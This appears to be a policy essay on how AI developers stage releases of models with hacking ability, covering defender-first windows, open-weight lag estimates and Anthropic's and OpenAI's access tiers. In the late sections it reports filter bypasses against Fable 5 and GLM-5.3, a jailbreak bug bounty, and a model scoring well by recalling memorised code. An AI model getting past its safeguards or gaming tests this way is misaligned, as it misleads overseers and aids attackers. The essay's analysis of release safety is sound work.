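Glover also considers harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to a series of AI releases that each add a little risk. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes, records a student's doubt that such a share is always big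 enough to make an act wrong, since everyone in Los Angeles pollutes the air a little. This doubt is weaker for advanced AI, because only a few companies share the responsibility.

Williams and Glover disagree about cases where refusing would make things worse. Glover thinks that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean let others suffer for it. Williams answers that treating one's moral objections as mere unpleasant feelings, to be weighed against other people's losses, means giving up one's integrity. Glover's position seems stronger for a company, because strangers it might have protected would suffer from its refusal, and its sense of integrity would do little to make up for that.

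Releasing a dangerous model makes less difference if attackers would have had the capability anyway, but the developer is still responsible for releasing it. Suppose two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same day, and criminals use both. Each developer can truthfully say that the criminals would have managed without its model. If that were a full defence, neither would be responsible for harm that they plainly caused together. Whether attackers would get the capability anyway can still affect which option is best. If they will have it next week regardless, a week's delay protects few people, and a release that helps defenders may be worth it.

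A company can use the same excuse to justify withholding a model. If it shuts hospitals out, it can say that this does them no harm because a rival will soon sell them something similar. But without evidence about both groups, a company can't assume that attackers will quickly find substitutes when it wants to release a model, and that defenders will when it wants to withhold one. If nobody else supplies a hospital, it stays unprotected, however confident the company was that somebody would.

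### When one mistaken developer is enough

The more developers there are who could release a dangerous model, the more likely it is that someone else will, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and five developers could each release one like it. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases. With ten developers that chance is 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent.

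The most optimistic developer in this example decides for everyone, which is a problem even if no developer is greedy or biased. Commercial pressure would make a mistaken release more likely by raising each developer's chance of error. If all five relied on the same test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay closer to 10 per cent, but there might be no developer to object when the test was wrong.

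The harm is greatest when nobody can reverse the act, and published model weights are very hard to recall. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one to do it.

A developer that alone favours release should ask why the others held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious it should be in a simple model where everyone's estimates are equally noisy. With two parties, each should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than about half a standard deviation above zero. With four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Developers could also share their evidence or take a majority vote, but a vote among those able to release would exclude anyone who thought the capability too dangerous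 to build.

The curse can also block good projects, because each additional veto makes useful releases less likely as well as harmful ones. If a scheme to protect hospitals needed the consent of all five developers, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the scheme would fail 41 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice against unilateral action. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the rest. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that a bias towards it did some good. Neither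 reply shows that unilateral action has usually been harmful. But AI companies reward being first, so they are not usually too cautious, and the warning against unilateral action fits them better than it fits a lone whistleblower.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

In early 1939 a few physicists faced a similar choice. German chemists had just split the uranium atom. If splitting it released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep any such result from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him.

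On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same question in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes the letter as a proposal to discuss such results privately and publish nothing if they pointed to a chain reaction. The actual letter, which survives in both men's papers, was much vaguer. Szilard wrote that colleagues were discussing whether to hold back publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie's team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

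The Columbia group had made the same discovery and had agreed to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support. The French replied on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of related work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and that its authors had been asked to cooperate. Joliot decided to publish anyway.

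In a letter that month, Joliot agreed with the principle of a pact but said it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. Weart adds other reasons. The French believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. They also feared that rivals would publish first, making it hard for the French to raise money for research on nuclear power.

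Joliot was right that an incomplete pact might fail. But he and Fermi were wrong to believe that physicists everywhere were racing to detect these neutrons. According to Weart, only one other group was doing a similar experiment when the French made their discovery, and that group, at Columbia, later proved willing to wait. The French expected someone else to publish, and by publishing first they removed much of Fermi's reason for holding back.

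Silence would probably have only delayed the spread of the idea. The discovery of fission was already public, and within about a year physicists in Germany and the Soviet Union had worked out for themselves that a reactor was possible. Even a short delay could have mattered with a war coming, though nobody can say how much.

Beliefs about what the other side would do could also be wrong in wartime. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he set off the British bomb project by confiding in his colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

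Physicists in America eventually agreed to withhold their results, and by 1940 they were doing so fairly consistently. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, but at Szilard's urging they did not publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurement wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable. According to the usual account, this led the Germans to give up on graphite and depend on heavy water, which was scarce. They might have discovered the mistake if Fermi and Anderson had published their result.

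## How long defenders have, and whether the time is enough

Keeping the graphite result secret helped only because German physicists did not get the right answer another way in time. A developer that gives selected defenders a dangerous capability before everyone else is likewise counting on attackers not finding a substitute too soon. During this defender-first window, defenders have to write repairs and get them installed before that happens, and before the developer releases the model to the public, because attackers can then use the model itself.

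### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a window works. It assumes that selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a constant rate of μ per year, so the average deployment takes 1/μ years. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, independently of how long the defenders take, and the developer releases the model publicly after τ years.

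For the window to work, defenders must finish at some time *t* before τ, while attackers still have no substitute. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is μ · exp(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers have found nothing by then is exp(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two, and adding up the results for every moment between the start of the window and public release, gives

∫₀^τ μ · exp(−μ*t*) · exp(−λ*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ)).

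The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no release date. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

Suppose μ is 2.5, λ is 2 and the window lasts half a year. Defenders need about five months on average and attackers need six. The fraction is 0.56 and the bracket is 0.89, so the window works about 50 per cent of the time. Attackers finish first in another 40 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 10 per cent the public release comes before either side finishes.

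Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success only to 55 per cent, and no window, however long, raises it above 56 per cent. If defenders worked twice as fast, they would succeed 69 per cent of the time within the original six-month window. At these rates, a developer with money to spend on defence should spend it on helping people install repairs before considering a longer hold.

In Commey's own, bleaker example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is 0.110, and even an unlimited window would raise it only to 0.111. The developer could truthfully announce that defenders had a year's head start, even though they would fail about nine times in ten.

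The formula describes a single representative deployment. Commey leaves out failed repairs and selected users who leak the capability, both of which would lower the chance of success. Commey also leaves out defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitute during the window, which would raise the protection achieved.

Many defenders also have to wait for someone else to finish. Suppose a hospital depends on a software supplier that takes 63 days on average to produce a repair, the figure that Landolt and colleagues use. The hospital then takes another six months on average to install it, which is an invented figure. Attackers again need six months on average. The supplier finishes before the attackers 74 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases the hospital does too. The hospital therefore has a 37 per cent chance of being protected in time even if the developer never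 releases the model, and a 28 per cent chance if the developer releases it publicly after six months.

### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

Security researchers faced a smaller version of this problem long before AI could find software flaws. Someone who discovers a flaw can publish it immediately, which informs users and attackers at the same time, or tell only the software's vendor, which may delay the repair while attackers discover the flaw independently.

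*Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how long a software flaw should be kept secret. In the model, a body acting in the public interest sets a protected period and discloses the flaw when it ends. The vendor decides when to release a patch. Patching quickly is expensive, and the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can shorten the protected period to hurry the vendor, but it should not shorten the period too much, because disclosing a flaw before a patch exists leaves users exposed.

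Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure. The attackers' search for a substitute corresponds to independent rediscovery, and deployment by selected defenders corresponds to the vendor's patch.

In practice, researchers settled on round numbers for disclosure deadlines. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. In 2021 it began to wait a further 30 days if the vendor had patched in time, so that users could install the patch before attackers read about the flaw. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, it allowed seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and vendors, has long used 45 days.

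Attackers with capable AI models can rediscover a flaw sooner, which favours a shorter deadline. But people also use these models to send vendors so many reports that vendors need longer to repair flaws. If repair times averaged 63 days and followed the same kind of random pattern as in Commey's formula, vendors would already miss a 90-day deadline for about a quarter of flaws.

A developer can't simply apply the 90-day deadline to the release of a model. With the rates from the first example, a 90-day window would work only 37 per cent of the time. A vendor that receives a report also knows exactly what it has to fix, whereas defenders with a new model still have to find the flaws. And while the threat of disclosure falls on the vendor responsible for the delay, the threat of release falls on everyone who runs vulnerable software, including many organisations the developer never gave early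 access.

### How fast attackers must be before release is better

Commey also calculates how quickly attackers must find substitutes before broad release beats controlled access. The calculation uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Commey discounts future harm at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so harm three years from now counts for about a third as much as harm today.

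We first assume that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Let *L* be the net loss from releasing the model rather than controlling it, counting all the costs and benefits of release, including what defenders gain and what opportunistic attackers do. Let *H* be the total discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would cause if they had the capability from the first day.

Now let the attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ. They will cause part of *H* even under control, and with discounting that part is λ/(λ+ρ). Release can be blamed only for the rest, so its disadvantage shrinks from *L* to *L* − *H* · λ/(λ+ρ). It reaches zero at the threshold

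λ* = ρ · θ/(1−θ), where θ = *L*/*H*.

Release is better than control only if attackers would find a substitute at a higher rate than this. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.53 a year, so release is better if attackers would take less than 23 months on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, they would have to find one in less than about four months on average. Both values of θ are invented.

Sometimes no threshold exists. If *L* is at least as large as *H*, release never becomes better than control, even if sophisticated attackers get a substitute on the first day. This happens when misuse by opportunists, or the harm from being unable to recall the weights, is bad enough even without sophisticated attackers. If *L* is zero or negative, release is at least as good as control from the start, because its benefits make up for all the harm attackers would do with the model.

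Someone who argues for publishing a model's weights because a foreign competitor will match the model in six months still needs evidence that a threshold exists for this model and that attackers are above it. Commey also shows that, under most conditions, the threshold falls if a wider group of defenders would produce more protection, for instance because volunteers know old software that no large company maintains. The advocate also has to show that the wider group would actually produce that protection.

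### Four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, where large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. The developer can control access indefinitely, give defenders a window before publishing the weights with safeguards, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, a 1.72-year window did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and controlled access did noticeably worse than both. The best window was close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is no guide to what a developer should do.

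The baseline values are guesses, so Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across a chosen range for each input. The inputs included how quickly each side finds substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse to expect and how fast selected defenders deploy. The table shows how often each policy came out best in this run and in a second run with all the ranges widened.

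| Policy | Best in, original ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey's percentages count combinations of assumptions regardless of how likely each combination is, so the 43.6 per cent in the first row is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right policy. Similarly, someone who tested an umbrella at every level of rainfall from zero to 100 millimetres a day would find it useful in nearly every test, but wouldn't learn how often it rains.

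The results also depend heavily on the ranges assumed for the model's inputs. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges, and in almost a third when they were wide. An analyst who favours control could get a much better result for it just by widening the ranges.

The success of controlled access depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Controlled access won 2.5 per cent of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. Its success rate fell from 25.3 per cent when the speed of finding substitutes was in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent when it was in the fastest. An estimate of how many amateurs would misuse the model may therefore be more useful to anyone deciding on a release than another estimate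 of how far behind China is.

Commey also gives open weights an advantage by assuming, in every combination, that they have larger general benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, than the other policies. Controlled access won 31.5 per cent of the time when these benefits were small and 6.5 per cent when they were large. Many people would accept Commey's assumption, but it is an opinion about the value of openness and has little to do with whether defenders have enough time.

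The defender-first window was often the best policy by only a small margin. In 118 of the 642 combinations where it ranked first, it produced less than 0.01 units more welfare than the next policy, while the typical margin across all the combinations was 0.227. In Commey's model, the window always ends with the developer publishing the weights, so the comparison also leaves out the route that Anthropic took in June 2026, from selected access to a hosted public model with filters.

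### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Nobody has measured λ, but several organisations have measured something similar. They test an open-weight model on a set of hacking tasks, find the first closed model to reach a similar score, and count the months between the two release dates. Open-weight models matter most here because they are the substitute that reaches the most attackers.

AISI published its estimate in July 2026. It gave models 70 separate tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after the model it most closely matched.

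AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

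AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined scores from several benchmarks with a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured AI models' offensive cyber ability by how long the tasks they could complete take a human expert. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. The length of task that leading models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed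 model.

The most recent estimate for hacking comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026). It uses Epoch AI's hacking index, which is built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well models construct exploits. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as high as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier.

| Evaluator | Date | What the evaluator tested | Lag |
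|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Length of hacking tasks in expert time | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 separate hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Combined score on several benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Index of about fifteen benchmarks | 6–7 months |

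The evaluators used different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer. The AISI figures are better evidence of a trend because one organisation produced both, but it has not published the model-by-model results for 2025.

The lag also depends on the task. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was much further behind at building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models.

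A month later, Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Chrome test. That test differs from the one used in July, but the new result would have worried a defender who had been reassured by the July result. AISI had warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work with or for Anthropic, put that delay at about five months for building exploits.

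GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that require a model to plan an attack and carry it through several dependent stages, and it completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve in separate evaluations, though the scenarios were not identical. Defenders may therefore have longer than the exploit tests suggest to prepare for intruders who need an AI model to run an attack from start to finish.

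Some scores may also overstate the models' abilities. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that it remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined. Remembering the original code won't help an attacker find a flaw that was always there. Closed models also use remembered code, so it's unclear which way this biases the lag.

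Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that it had averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most recently, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

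These numbers are a poor guide to hacking, because developers can deliberately limit that ability. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This cut the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If other developers did the same, open models could catch up in everything else and stay behind in hacking. But a single developer that didn't would be enough to give everyone access to a model with stronger hacking ability.

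### Why attackers may have more or less time than the lag

An attacker's wait ends when that attacker has a model good enough for a particular job, but the lag is measured from one release date to another. A six-month lag therefore doesn't establish that attackers wait six months on average, which is what λ = 2 means in the first example.

Attackers may steal a model or buy access through an intermediary before any open-weight equivalent exists. They also don't always need an equivalent. A gang that breaks into badly maintained networks may have found the models available a year ago good enough, in which case a new restriction gives its victims no extra time.

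Developers can also publish a model's weights some time after announcing or selling it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began selling access to the model, and OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Running published weights can also take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, a much wider gap than a four-month lag would suggest.

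Hardware probably holds attackers back less than these numbers imply, because they can rent access from companies that host open models. In the Firefox experiment, none of those companies blocked the work. Safeguards won't add much delay either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Turning a working exploit into a successful intrusion takes longer.

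These differences greatly affect the result, even when the published lag is the same. If the defenders and the six-month window are those of the first example, the defenders' chance of success falls from 50 to 29 per cent when the attacker needs two months on average, and rises to 59 per cent when the attacker needs a year.

Defenders' chances also depend on how the likelihood of attackers finding a substitute is spread over time. A constant rate of 2 a year gives attackers a 39 per cent chance of finding one within three months. This makes sense for theft, which could happen on any day, but not for an open-weight release, which reaches everyone at once. If attackers had no other route and the release came after exactly six months, the same defenders would finish first 71 per cent of the time. Treating a lag as a constant rate can therefore make defenders' chances look worse than they are,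 although defenders rarely know the date of a rival's release in advance.

Measurements of the defenders' side are even scarcer. Commey lists the time defenders need to put protection in place after getting a model among the quantities that nobody has measured. Without it, we can't tell whether a lag of any length gives them enough time. Mozilla could find and fix hundreds of flaws within a few months of getting the model, but other defenders are in a much worse position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If the hospital needed two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers took six months on average to find a substitute, a six-month window would protect the hospital in time in only 14 per cent of cases.

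## Staged release: who is admitted, to what, and when access widens

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps. Besides the length of the window, the developer has to decide five things for each step: who may use the model, which of its abilities they can use, through what interface, under what monitoring, and what must be true before the next step. Tighter limits on one of these can allow looser limits on another. For instance, a developer might not trust a small hospital to safeguard a powerful hacking model, but could still let the hospital submit its software for the model to repair.

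### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs. It announced the model on 14 February but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. Staging gave it time to watch what people did with the smaller versions while a few universities studied the larger ones.

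The findings were mildly reassuring. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so moving to the full version added little credibility. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

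Critics called the exercise hype, and academics complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't run. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine The Gradient that Photoshop had done little damage because everybody knows about it, and that releasing GPT-2 would teach people the same wariness about text. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version for anyone to download. It was much like the original, and they had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

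GPT-2's release is weak evidence that staging works, because the feared harm didn't appear but nobody can say whether the delay prevented it. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, and everyone got the same version at each stage. In 2026, developers more often gave different people different permissions on the same model, so they had to decide who should get what.

### Promote, manage or deny

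Differential access means choosing access rules so that defenders gain more than attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term to a report they published in 2025. That report describes three approaches, from loosest to tightest.

A developer that promotes access makes the capability widely available, perhaps as open weights, and may also pay or help defenders to adopt it. This suits modest capabilities and those that open models already match. A developer that manages access checks who its users are and controls which functions each can use. This costs more to run and reaches fewer people, so the report suggests favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. A developer that denies access by default admits only a few closely vetted and monitored defenders or, in the extreme case, limits access to itself and governments. The report reserves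 this approach for the highest risks, such as a model that would let its users attack with the power of a state.

Other organisations can still benefit under deny by default. A government that controlled such a model could use it to run test attacks on consenting organisations, then tell them what it found.

A developer choosing between the approaches first assesses what the model can do for attack and defence, including what it could do if others trained it further. The developer then sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who can achieve it. The report rates defenders on how much depends on them and on how safely they can handle a powerful tool, with more competence required for more capable models.

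This rule is awkward for hospitals, because a lot depends on them but many of them couldn't handle the tool safely. The report proposes reaching them through security companies, or through more limited tools built from the model.

The right approach can also change while the model stays the same. Once anyone can download an equally good hacking model, withholding the original from defenders achieves much less, and the developer has a reason to move towards promoting access. The report sets no numerical thresholds, so two careful developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

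Anthropic's Project Glasswing closely resembles one of the report's proposals, a small coalition of organisations central to the software supply chain. The report named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples of suitable members, and all three joined. But Ee and Kraprayoon complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that work in a real hospital or water utility, and fund engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

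### One model in two versions

Anthropic went through a long sequence of stages in 2026, including a retreat.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | About fifty organisations got Mythos Preview |
| Early June | Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, and existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Everyone lost access to both |
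| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 1 July | The public got Fable 5 back |
| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 1 September | The public got Fable 5.1, and vetted partners got Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Vetted organisations got Mythos 5.2 |

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were robust enough, though it admitted they were stricter than ideal. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

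Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its filters. When they detect a risky request, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's skills, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. This harms innocent users less than a refusal would, while giving attackers roughly what a public model already offered. The filters therefore directly target counterfactual uplift, the help an attacker gains beyond what was already available. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

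Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from customers who reach them through another company's platform, because some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless. The company promises not to train models on this data and logs every time a person looks at it.

Anthropic shut off both models three days after launch because of US export controls. The government had imposed them after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass gave attackers almost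 no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the filters and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Before the public regained access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also interrupts more harmless coding work than before, which makes the product slightly less useful.

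The episode showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, a developer could decide in advance which bypasses call for a better filter and which should end a release stage. The June proposal did not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

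In August Anthropic changed the interface to Mythos 5 because, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they get back only a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. They can't ask Mythos for an exploit, and a person has to approve each patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that defenders already use, which is close to what the 2025 report recommended for hospitals. A list of flaws is still valuable to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

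By November, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and a parallel programme served life scientists. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5, which launched at $10 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $50 per million it wrote. Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40. Users whose work the filters don't affect may have little reason to apply, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on one test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3.

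The 30-day retention rule remains the default but now has exceptions. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring that runs on records stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some verified security customers with existing zero-retention agreements can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping any of their data. Anthropic has to rely more on its vetting of these customers.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

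OpenAI began with a wider group but unlocked fewer capabilities for most of its members. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April it added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. At that point only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

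OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each access level allowed in May. When a user asked for an exploit for a flaw that was already public, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and the version for verified defenders wrote it. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live target, only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking. As with Fable and Mythos, verified users mostly got permission to use skills the public model already had.

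In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters around the general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gives access to models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, Sol completed 1.5 per cent with the filters on and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

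Blue is meant for reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches, so this test understates its usefulness. But a defender who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a vendor will take it seriously may find Blue little better than the public model. Some security researchers have complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

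Members have to verify their identity, accept limits on what they use the models for and sign legal attestations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also required everyone with an individual account to use a hardware security key from September. This prevents people from easily bypassing the vetting with a vetted member's stolen password. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI has also warned that it may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them.

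In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, so it delayed the model's release to strengthen and test its protections. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. The training pauses limited work inside the company, which restrictions on customers do not affect.

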